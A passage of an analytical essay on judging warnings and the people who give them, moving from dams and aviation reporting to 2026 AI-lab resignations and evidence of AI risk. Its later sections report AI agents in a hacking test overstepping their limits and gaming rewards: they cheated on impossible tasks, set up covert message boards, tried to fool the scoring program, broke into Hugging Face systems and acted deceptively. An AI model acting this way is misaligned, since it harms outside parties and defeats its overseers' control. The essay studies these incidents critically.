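The casualty figures deserve more weight than people's recollections of what they did, but places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that the researchers could not measure. False alarms probably do some damage to later warnings, and the damage seems to depend more on what people believe about the warnings than on the true error rate. A council can include this damage in the threshold. If each false alarm does further harm worth 1, the threshold rises from 2% to about 3%, still far below the surveyor's 10%.

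### Repeated warnings before an unknown limit

Sometimes one person repeatedly gives the same kind of warning while the danger grows. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander imagines a patient who wants to take an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, so he takes 1,000 mg and dies.

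The doctor never made a false prediction. He said each time that the next dose might be dangerous, and since every drug is toxic at some dose, he was bound to give several such warnings before reaching the toxic one. Alexander calculates that a few uneventful steps should count for little. Suppose a listener gives even odds to two theories, one in which each step has a 2% chance of disaster and another in which there is no risk. After three safe steps, the probability of the first theory falls only from 50% to 48.5%.

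The engineer would be in the doctor's position if the operator raised the reservoir by a metre every year and she objected every time. If the council thought the level that would break the dam was equally likely to be in any of the next ten metres, the first metre would carry a 10% risk. After five safe years, her record would appear worse, but her next warning would be more urgent, because only five possibilities would be left and the sixth metre would carry a 20% risk.

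That result depends on the council knowing that the limit lies within ten metres. If it had no idea of the scale, five safe metres would be some evidence that the dam was much stronger than feared, and the sixth might be less risky than the first. Alexander recommends starting with the assumption that risk rises at each step and keeping it unless real evidence arrives. This is good advice when there is a sound reason to expect risk to rise, as it does with larger doses of a toxin or with age.

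He also describes a case where the argument fails. A woman he calls Penny Panic announces before every election that a certain party will become a dictatorship if it wins, and it never does. Nothing makes this outcome more likely with each election, so she can't claim to be approaching a limit. How quickly listeners should give up on her depends on the probability she states. If she says 2%, three terms without a dictatorship are hardly any evidence against her. If she says 90% and a listener had given her even odds of being right, the same three terms should reduce the listener's belief in her theory to about 0.1%.

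### Scoring warners on the probabilities they state

A warner who never states a probability can't be held to one. Grace sees this as a problem because most warnings concern events that probably won't happen, and warners shouldn't be able to use that fact to excuse any number of failures. She also thinks the usual remedy, mocking people whose predicted dangers didn't appear, leads people to keep quiet about real risks until they are certain. She proposes keeping detailed records of what people and movements predict and scoring them numerically.

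Grace doesn't name a scoring rule. The simplest in common use is the Brier score, which takes the difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't) and squares it. Lower scores are better. Imagine 20 dams, two of which break:

| | Probability stated for each dam | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful engineer** | 10% | 0.09 |
| **Alarmist** | 90% | 0.73 |
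| **Operator who always says the dam is safe** | 0% | 0.10 |

The alarmist scores terribly, as she should. But the operator scores almost as well as the careful engineer, although he gave no warning of two disasters. A logarithmic rule better separates the operator from the engineer, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible that then happens. Under any rule, judging forecasts of rare dangers requires a long record. Even if the engineer's 10% is right for every dam, all 20 might hold, and the operator would then have a perfect score.

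Scoring is also limited because a warning may be counted as false when people heeded it and prevented the harm, and because nobody can build up a record on something that can happen only once. Both problems are smaller if the warner also predicts events that can be checked sooner, such as how far a gauge will rise in the next wet fortnight. People who dismiss warnings should also state their probabilities so that others can score them.

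### Procedures that separate the report from the reporter

Many organisations have found ways to examine a report without first judging the person who made it, and aviation has one of the best known. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same high ground. They had told their own company, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots.

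Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration because people were reluctant to confess mistakes to the regulator that could punish them. NASA's analysts can phone the reporter with questions. They then remove the names before anyone else sees the report. Someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

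The system raises the hit rate, in the sense used for the engineer, because people who would have kept quiet now speak. It also prevents readers from dismissing a report because of who wrote it. The analysts can phone the reporter, which avoids the main weakness of anonymous hotlines. But NASA does not verify most reports, so an airline that reads one still has to find out whether the problem exists.

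Someone independent should inspect the foundation. If the dam's operator chooses and pays the inspector, the inspector's reassurance is worth little more than the operator's own. The council could ask the engineer and the operator each to name inspectors they would accept, and hire one who appears on both lists. It should also keep any inquiry into the engineer's health separate and put different people in charge of it, so that a finding about her sleep can't end the inspection the way an opinion about Mollath's mental state ended the tax inquiry.

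The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal procedure for examining warnings from its own staff. An employee who disagrees with a technical decision can file a dissent. A panel that did not make the decision reviews the dissent, and a senior manager has to answer it in writing.

A written review of a warning is useful even when little harm follows. *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (Eaves, Dyer and Renwick, 2026) describes an evacuation of coastal homes in Wellington, New Zealand, where huge waves arrived but did limited damage. Critics asked whether officials had overreacted. Eaves and colleagues want officials to justify warnings clearly and publish a review after each event. California already requires such reviews, but Eaves and colleagues think reviews of this kind often focus on what the agency learned and do too little to rebuild public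 trust.

The council should do the same for warnings it rejects. Its minutes should give the probability it assigned to a flood, the costs it assumed, and the gauge reading that would make it reconsider. If the minutes mention only the engineer's bad nights and the repair contract, the next council will see that this one judged the engineer without checking the gauges.

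## Warnings about AI and the case made against those who give them

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on the social network X that he was resigning from Anthropic, which makes the AI chatbot Claude. He had joined from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Within two days commentators were arguing about his rank, his friends and his politics.

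### What Coxon claimed

His posts contain three claims that a listener has to judge separately:

1. Many people who build AI believe that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and they say so more plainly in private than in public.
2. OpenAI and Anthropic are behaving irresponsibly by racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, that can improve itself.
3. The danger is real and close.

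Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* gives his reasons and translates most of the posts into Croatian. He expects systems that can hack anything and acquire real power and resources. He thinks many people at OpenAI haven't taken in what is at stake. He says people at Anthropic have, but they believe that nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore build such systems first. He is hopeful about agreements between American companies to slow down, but thinks that preventing a global race might take something as costly as a temporary ban on making models more capable. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, but not fake.

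Coxon was best placed to make the first claim, since he heard his colleagues talk, and it gained support almost at once. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's behaviour match what people intend, replied on X that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of that at more than 10% within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Hubinger was conceding a failing of the company he still worked for, so his reply is good evidence of what he believes. It is much weaker evidence for the third claim, because he gave a personal estimate without explaining in the post how he reached it.

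The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) soon merged the two men's statements. It described a forecast of a more than 10% chance that everyone would be dead by the next football World Cup, in 2030, which combines Coxon's date with Hubinger's probability. If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over ten years, the chance by the summer of 2030 would be about 4%. He may not think it is spread evenly, but anyone who later scores his forecast should use his own statement rather than the newspaper's version.

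### What his circumstances show

Coxon had spent about three years at the two companies, most of them at OpenAI. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. That job gave him a good view of how fast the models were improving, but a poorer view of what executives decide and no special knowledge of how AI might kill eight billion people. He rejects the label "whistleblower", according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, because he revealed no company secrets and was only saying publicly what researchers say to each other. Listeners therefore shouldn't assume he has seen decisive proof that he can't share.

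Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he left after four months, and that employees must stay for six to keep any of their shares. Someone who mainly wanted money and attention could have waited two more months and had both. Giving up the shares is therefore a costly signal of sincerity, but how costly is hard to judge without knowing what they were worth to him. He also gained a very large audience, although he says the response surprised him.

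He is right that he can no longer profit from raising Anthropic's value, but he still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. What those shares suggest about his motives depends on how his warning affects OpenAI. He has probably made himself poorer if the warning leads to strict limits on AI, but he may have made himself richer if fear attracts investors, as some critics claim. A critic who says that he wants to cripple the industry has to count the shares as evidence that he is sincere.

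Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Volunteering this weakened his own case, which is a reason to think him honest. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, summarising his interview with the Wall Street Journal, adds that he found the company's safety efforts sincere. He was worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". But since he had not seen this happen at Anthropic, his second claim, as it applies to the company, is an inference from how competition works, and anyone who understands the competition can assess it as well as he can.

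The commentator Jordan Schachtel disputed Coxon's length of service at Anthropic, claiming to have proof that it was less than two months. This hardly matters for judging Coxon's competence, since most of his experience came from OpenAI, but it matters a little more for judging his honesty. If Schachtel were right, Coxon would have misstated how close he was to receiving his shares, and listeners would have some reason to check his other statements about himself.

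### Attacks on Coxon himself

Some critics attacked Coxon's state of mind. Nathan Hamiel, who writes about the risks of new technology, called the claim of approaching extinction preposterous in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026) and wrote that Coxon was "huffing the fumes from the AI psychosis factory". Nathan Halberstadt wrote on X that Coxon came from an extreme part of the "EA cult". EA is effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members regard AI as a leading danger.

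These are insults, and neither man offered evidence about anyone's health. But the insults contain a claim worth taking seriously, that people who expect catastrophe spend their time with others who expect it and strengthen each other's belief. If so, ten warnings from that circle should count as far fewer than ten independent ones. This doesn't make any one of them false, and people who spend their time among AI enthusiasts can reinforce each other's beliefs in the same way.

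Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center made the political charge, writing that the resignation looked like the start of a well-funded publicity operation to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) collects the evidence. Three well-known campaigners on AI risk reposted Coxon's announcement within 15 minutes. In 2022 Coxon received a scholarship of about $20,000 from a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who funds campaigns to regulate AI. Moskovitz has also invested in Anthropic, so he also has a financial reason not to want it regulated out of business. When a television interviewer asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on going public, he answered, "Not at all." He told the Wall Street Journal that he had decided on his own to leave and then sought advice from friends and members of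 the AI safety community.

Those two answers are consistent only if "working with" someone means more than taking their advice. A listener may reasonably think Coxon's first answer was incomplete. But both sincere and insincere warners would plan an announcement with sympathetic friends, and Townhall concedes that none of this necessarily disproves what he said.

Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, makes a better argument in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He grants that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt and that Coxon is "the real thing technically". But he objects that the public heard about a programmer who became alarmed by his work, when Coxon had moved in circles worried about AI before he worked on a large model. Goertzel thinks Coxon had already reached his conclusion before he started that work.

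If true, this would make a warning weaker evidence, as some invented figures show. Suppose a researcher who arrives convinced will eventually warn the public 90% of the time if the danger is real and 70% if it isn't. Her warning has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, which raises the probability of danger from 5% to about 6%. A researcher who arrives with an open mind might warn 60% of the time if the danger is real and 10% if it isn't. Her warning would have a ratio of 6 and raise the probability from 5% to 24%.

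Coxon seems to fall somewhere between the two. At school he read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the danger. But the Wall Street Journal's profile, which the Hindustan Times carried, reports that he wasn't known at OpenAI for being vocal about safety. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher". A friend tried to talk him out of pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, but he stayed. Coxon says that progress in mathematics then came much faster than he had expected. This history suggests that he didn't join the industry to denounce it, although his reading may still have influenced how he interpreted what he saw.

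Others objected to his youth or rank. Townhall objected that he spoke with the confidence of an executive when he was a junior employee. In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball calls him a "junior researcher" and says he and Hubinger may be "mere foot soldiers". Rank is a fair objection to claims that depend on access to the boardroom, but Coxon's main claims don't. Ball admits that nobody can make this objection to Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. Hinton called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable". If a junior researcher and a founder of the field give the same warning, its critics need an objection that doesn't depend on rank.

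### Gary Marcus defends the man and rejects the conclusion

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of claims made for AI, judges the argument separately from the person making it. In Marcus (2026), *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, he accuses people on the political right of trying to assassinate Coxon's character. He says there is no real evidence that Coxon is a Democratic operative, and that it is absurd to call someone entry-level after more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

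Marcus then considers what Coxon could know. He accepts Coxon as a witness to what people at the two companies think, and treats Hubinger's reply as corroboration. He sees less reason to believe that such people understand how the world works outside their technical speciality. In particular, he thinks they know very little about war, although they are in effect predicting one between humans and machines.

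Marcus argues that the conclusion requires several things to be true at once. Machines would have to be trying to take over, which he doesn't believe they are or soon will be. They would have to be superintelligent, which he presumes will happen but hasn't yet. People would have to fail to unplug them. Even then, someone would have to explain how a motive and great intelligence would lead to the death of every human being, and Marcus says he has never seen this done well. The best attempt he knows is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but he finds its explanation weak. He has to assume that Coxon relies on something similar, because Coxon had not set out an argument of his own.

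This is a fair criticism of a warning that gives the listener little to check, but it's less clear how far it lowers the probability of extinction. If each of the four steps had an even chance, given the ones before, that probability would be about 6%, which few people would dismiss. Marcus tells readers they needn't worry about extinction by 2030, so he must think some of the steps are very unlikely by then. The short deadline makes his position easier to defend. Hubinger's estimate covers a decade, and the fact that superintelligence hasn't arrived yet is weaker evidence against that.

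Michael Vermeer, who studies technology and security at the research organisation RAND, also criticises the forecasts rather than the forecasters. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes him as saying the forecasts are "better understood as prophecies", because each depends on assumptions nobody can test. In a study, Vermeer and his colleagues found that an actor trying to cause human extinction would face serious obstacles, but they couldn't rule extinction out.

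Marcus says that "doomers", as their opponents call them, are superb at getting publicity and money, and that investors put in billions more each time someone says that AI will kill us all. If he is right about the investors, a person who wants less AI may do harm by giving such a warning. That would matter in deciding whether to give the warning, but it wouldn't change how large the danger is.

Marcus does not think AI is safe either. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in October he was warning that AI would cause deaths and that self-regulation was not enough. Someone who cites him against Coxon to oppose all regulation leaves out these warnings.

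### When the company gives the warning

Executives at AI companies have also said that their technology could be catastrophic, and there are much stronger grounds for suspecting their motives. Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, coined the word *criti-hype* in 2021 for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts about its product and only adds that the product is dangerous. Hamiel calls the corporate version the "human extinction humble brag". Saying that a company's software could wipe out humanity implies that the software is very powerful, which makes the company more attractive to investors. Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise urges readers not to trust the industry's account of where the technology is heading.

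Ball adds that the industry has set the terms of the debate. If AI is dangerous because it is the product of special genius, then only the geniuses can be trusted to explain it. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In her view, insiders are believed uncritically whether they promise paradise or doom, while outside critics end up in a "sceptics box". Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert, fears that writing rules for a future fantasy would distract governments from the power that companies already have.

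A second version of the charge is that large companies want regulation because it would burden smaller rivals more. Some of Coxon's critics apply this theory to him, describing his resignation as a way to get rules that suit the biggest firms.

Bender's point about expertise is strong. Knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on war, government or disease, and Marcus says much the same. The charge about motives supports less than the people who make it usually conclude. Suppose a company that profits from fear would warn of catastrophe 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it were not. A listener who put the probability of the danger at 5% before the warning should then raise it to only about 5.6%. The listener can nearly ignore the warning but has no reason to lower the estimate because of it, just as Stalin had no reason to lower his because of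 the British warning.

One reply to the charge is that the worry is older than the companies. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a year before OpenAI began and seven years before Anthropic did. Bill Joy wrote his essay about Kaczynski's passage in 2000, and Ball himself traces stories of machines overthrowing people back to the nineteenth century. The companies didn't invent the fear to sell chatbots. They can still exploit it, though, so this reply leaves open why an executive repeats it today.

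Another reply is that companies sometimes make statements that could lose them money. At the end of September, Reuters and the Financial Times reported on a leaked copy of Anthropic's prospectus, the document that tells investors what they would be buying in its planned sale of shares. According to the Los Angeles Times, the prospectus included a warning that the company's work could pose "existential risks to humanity". This seems unlikely to be advertising, because it could put investors off.

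But the statement is less costly than it looks. Companies list many risks in a prospectus because investors can sue over a serious risk that was left out, and have little ground to complain about one that was disclosed. Suppose a company that took extinction seriously would include such a statement 95% of the time, and one that privately thought the risk was nonsense would include it 40% of the time. The statement is then some evidence that the company is sincere, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, but like any costly signal, it is not evidence that the company is right.

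Holding back a product means giving up sales, so it is stronger evidence of a company's sincerity than a public warning. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that OpenAI cancelled the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in late September after the model did badly in internal tests of alignment and showed more deception. A company that only wanted to look powerful would have had little reason to do this. But OpenAI might also have cancelled the model to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits, so the decision shows that it took a nearer and more ordinary danger seriously, but is only weak evidence that it expects extinction.

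Hamiel argues that if warnings like Coxon's hurt the companies, they would try to silence or contradict him, and instead they are "doubling down". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. But both an executive who believed the warning and one who found it good for business would say that, so the reaction doesn't help a listener tell them apart.

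### The same test for people who dismiss the danger

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies use to train and run their models. He said he admired Coxon's courage, but he questioned his claims about the future and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. His reply was more courteous than most. But Nvidia would lose a great deal if governments limited the training of large models, so Huang had a strong reason to dismiss the danger whether or not it was real. If he would dismiss it 97% of the time when there was none and 90% of the time when there was, his dismissal lowers a 5% prior probability of danger to about 4.7%. His opinion of what chips can do is much stronger evidence, because customers test it every day.

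President Donald Trump responded that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the country needed. Taken literally, this is a claim about what to do, and a person could believe it while thinking the danger from AI is large. Trump also has political reasons to oppose restrictions on an industry that is driving investment, and to present himself as sufficient protection. His response therefore doesn't help a listener judge whether AI is dangerous. The Chinese government's reply, which called the American executives' concerns "fearmongering", deserves the same caution, since China has AI companies that are trying to catch up.

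Goertzel has staked his career on human-level AI being worth building. None of these interests shows that the sceptics are wrong. Anyone who discounts Coxon because of his friends or his shares should discount Huang at least as heavily, and then consider the arguments that remain on each side.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are partly wishful, which applies to both sides. She said technology executives may think their fortunes and bunkers protect them more than they do. An executive who underestimates his own exposure could sincerely accept a risk he would reject if he thought he shared it equally. Véliz also suspects that some people's talk of doom is at least partly marketing.

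### Blake Lemoine and the alarm that came too early

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot system LaMDA was sentient, meaning it could feel. He published conversations in which it described fears and a wish for recognition. Google disagreed, put him on leave, and dismissed him in July. Most specialists also rejected his claim.

They could do so without discussing Lemoine, because he had published his evidence. A program trained on vast amounts of human writing will produce sentences about fear and loneliness if a conversation leads that way, whether or not it feels anything. The transcripts therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom Ball quotes, thinks that when a machine uses language, people readily see consciousness where it doesn't exist.

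Some writers on AI use the term *Lemoine effect* for the possibility that people will rightly reject a premature alarm about a new technology, then reject later alarms because they remember the first. It resembles the cry-wolf effect, but the later warning comes from someone else and may concern a much more capable system.

The first alarm about a gradually changing technology is likely to come too early, because when thousands of people with different thresholds for speaking out are watching it, the first to speak will usually have one of the lowest. Lemoine's mistake reflects his threshold and the kind of evidence he relied on. It is a good reason to distrust the next person who offers a moving conversation as proof that an AI has feelings, but almost no reason to distrust Coxon, who made a different claim about later systems. Nobody has measured how strong the Lemoine effect is, and the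 mixed results on false alarms about tornadoes and floods are a reason not to assume it is large.

### Guilt by association

In April 2026 somebody attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Some opponents of AI warnings used the attack to discredit people who had always argued peacefully, suggesting that talk of extinction leads to violence.

Alarming language may make violence more likely. That is a serious concern, and it gives warners a reason to choose their words carefully and condemn attacks, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. When millions of people hear a frightening claim, a few of them may be violent, whether the claim is correct or mistaken. Readers could assess the reasoning in Kaczynski's passage about machines even though he was a murderer, and their task was harder than judging peaceful warners, who hadn't attacked anybody.

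Goertzel makes a milder association by reminding readers that Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud, belonged to the effective altruism movement. He says it would be unfair to blame the whole movement for Bankman-Fried's crimes, but then says the connection is not a coincidence. If the movement taught its members that good ends excuse deception, readers would have a reason to check what members say. That reason would apply to a particular member only to the extent that he had accepted the teaching, and Goertzel himself thinks Coxon believes what he says.

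### The warnings that followed

Joe Benton had already left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, which evaluates AI models, and wrote that "we may not survive" the race to build machines smarter than any human. Since Coxon resigned, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Alex Turner, who has worked at Google DeepMind, have also warned the public.

On 3 October David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic explaining why he had resigned from OpenAI. He had worked there for three and a half years, led the writing of the safety reports for 12 major model releases, and helped draft the document that sets out how OpenAI decides whether a model is too risky to release. He argues that the company releases systems, finds the problems and then strengthens its safeguards. In his view, this makes periodic failures inevitable, and the failures are growing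 as the models become more capable. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slower planning and several layers of protection.

Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes him as calling his resignation "something of a cliché", since so many colleagues had gone before him. How strongly these departures suggest danger depends on how many would be expected anyway. As an invented example, suppose the leading companies employ 2,000 researchers, and each has a 0.2% chance of resigning with a public warning in a given year even if the danger is small. The chance of at least one such resignation is then 98%, so the fact that one has occurred is almost no evidence of serious danger. If a real danger would triple each person's chance, the expected number rises from 4 to 12. Exactly 12 resignations would then be about 180 times as likely if the danger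 were real than if it were small, while only four would be evidence against a real danger.

That calculation wrongly treats the decisions as independent. Benton and Coxon were on the same British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Several of the warners have had the same employers, and each resignation that gets attention makes the next one easier. Also, employees who think the danger is small and stay don't make the news. The departures are therefore much weaker evidence than a factor of 180 implies, although probably stronger than a single resignation.

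Robinson's warning adds to Coxon's because the two did different jobs. Coxon could describe how quickly models improved and what his colleagues feared, while Robinson could describe how OpenAI handled safety before a release. Robinson focused his criticism on that and gave no date for the end of humanity. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said that the decision to speak was his alone. Disclosing the firm himself left critics with less to expose, although his statement can't prove that nobody influenced him.

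OpenAI answered Robinson's complaint without attacking him. It said that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, that it was working with more outside evaluators, and that it was improving its real-time monitoring of models. Robinson had argued that such improvements tend to come after the failure. He cited a July incident in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face.

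## What can be checked in the AI warnings without trusting the warner

Nobody has to take Robinson's word for the Hugging Face break-in, because Hugging Face reported it before anyone there knew whose agents were responsible. Other parts of the usual warning about AI are harder to check. The warning normally combines four claims, which depend on the speaker to very different degrees:

| Claim | What a listener can check | How much rests on the speaker |
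|---|---|---|
| **People inside the AI companies are afraid** | Surveys and signed statements | A good deal, since only they know what they believe |
| **AI systems already act outside their instructions** | Computer records held by several organisations | Little |
| **Their abilities are growing fast** | Tests run by outside groups | Very little |
| **Human extinction could follow within years** | The argument, if the speaker gives one | Nearly everything, if the speaker gives only a number |

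### Whether people inside the companies are afraid

A listener can check how many of Coxon's former colleagues have signed a similar statement, though not what they privately believe. On 28 July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories. The blogger thezvi reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development, in case they are needed, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

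Andrew Trask compared the signatures on the evening of the 28th with the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn:

| | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| **OpenAI** | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| **Google and DeepMind** | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| **Together** | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The other 96% may be unworried, may have disliked the wording, or may never have seen the letter. The LinkedIn figures presumably include people in sales and accounts, and thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior staff. The letter therefore shows that more than a thousand insiders accept its warning about control, but not what a typical employee thinks.

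The letter never mentions extinction, so it is also weak evidence of how many signatories fear it. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that the world was in a "deadly race", while another OpenAI signatory opposed stopping and looked forward to "a thousand beautiful futures". Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complained that the letter played down the danger to get more signatures.

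Signing was not much of a sacrifice either, because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. Some people may still have seen a risk, since 267 of the 1,134 signatories are anonymous in the copy of the list saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026).

Surveys reach people who have no employer to please. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, told TVW that the median researcher in a survey by the group AI Impacts saw "something like a 10% chance" that AI "kills us all". The survey's report, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), is less stark because the question covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes outcomes that people survive. The 2,778 respondents had published in leading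 AI conferences and journals, and made up about 15% of those invited.

The survey's median answer was 10% when the question asked about humans failing to control AI, but only 5% when it asked about AI advances in general. The general question includes everything in the specific one, so its answer should be at least as high. Different people answered the two questions, but the lower answer to the general question still suggests that few had a settled estimate. The survey is good evidence that worry is common among researchers, but not a reliable measure of how large the danger is.

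### Whether AI systems act outside their instructions

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which gives an AI agent a piece of software with a known flaw and instructs it to break in using only that flaw. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that an estimated 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, which the test's designers had not intended. Many of the agents given an impossible task looked for a way to cheat.

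OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all fetched software from the same store, and one began leaving messages there in folder names. About 1,200 agents came to use this as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce the code that counted as proof of success. But they wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the code, so they looked for ways to fool the program. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about the scoring. Their recorded reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

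OpenAI's own technical report says that the agents obtained administrator-level control of part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

The best confirmation comes from the victim, Hugging Face. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. When OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account that the agents had used for storage. The two companies had traced the attack from opposite ends, and Hugging Face had no obvious reason to invent a break-in that exposed its own weaknesses.

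METR's investigation adds detail, but it was less independent. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. It also admits that its wish to keep companies cooperating influenced some drafting decisions.

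The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but isn't confident that it would have caught them. METR also found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and once failed to say explicitly that an agent had behaved deceptively. These problems cast much more doubt on METR's account of the agents' reasons than on whether the break-in happened.

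### Rebellion or poor supervision

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to stories about rogue agents that scheme and escape. The Los Angeles Times quotes her as writing that "the blame lies with the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions".

OpenAI's report gives her plenty of support. To measure the models' full ability to hack, the company had switched off safeguards that its public products have. An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. A security alert on 27 June led staff to another improvised message board, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software store. OpenAI blocked that route and resumed testing on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs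 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concludes that the company missed several warnings.

The Los Angeles Times column goes further and says the systems were still under their handlers' control. That is hard to accept, since OpenAI didn't learn that its own agents were probably behind the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended. But Mitchell's explanation is compatible with the claim that AI systems act outside their instructions. A company can be at fault for failing to contain its systems and still learn from that failure how they behave when they aren't contained.

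The claim also does not require malice. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI considers the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. Some models had earned rewards by cheating during training, which made them more likely to cheat again.

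The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar experience later in July. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its agents had access to the open internet and that some safety filters were off. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. They all failed and did no known harm, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that AISI saw signs of "potentially deceptive behaviours" and had not expected anything so severe.

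Pinsent Masons, a law firm, mentions a suspicion that such incidents are stunts to show off powerful products. AISI doesn't sell AI, so the suspicion hardly applies to it, although an institute that studies AI risks gains importance when it finds some. A more serious weakness, which the firm also reports, is that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. Its results therefore show agents doing things nobody wanted, while the OpenAI case also shows them ignoring a written restriction.

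Neither case shows how often this happens in ordinary use. OpenAI says a model's tendency to attack its infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. That figure comes from the company's own test, which outsiders should repeat.

### How fast abilities are growing

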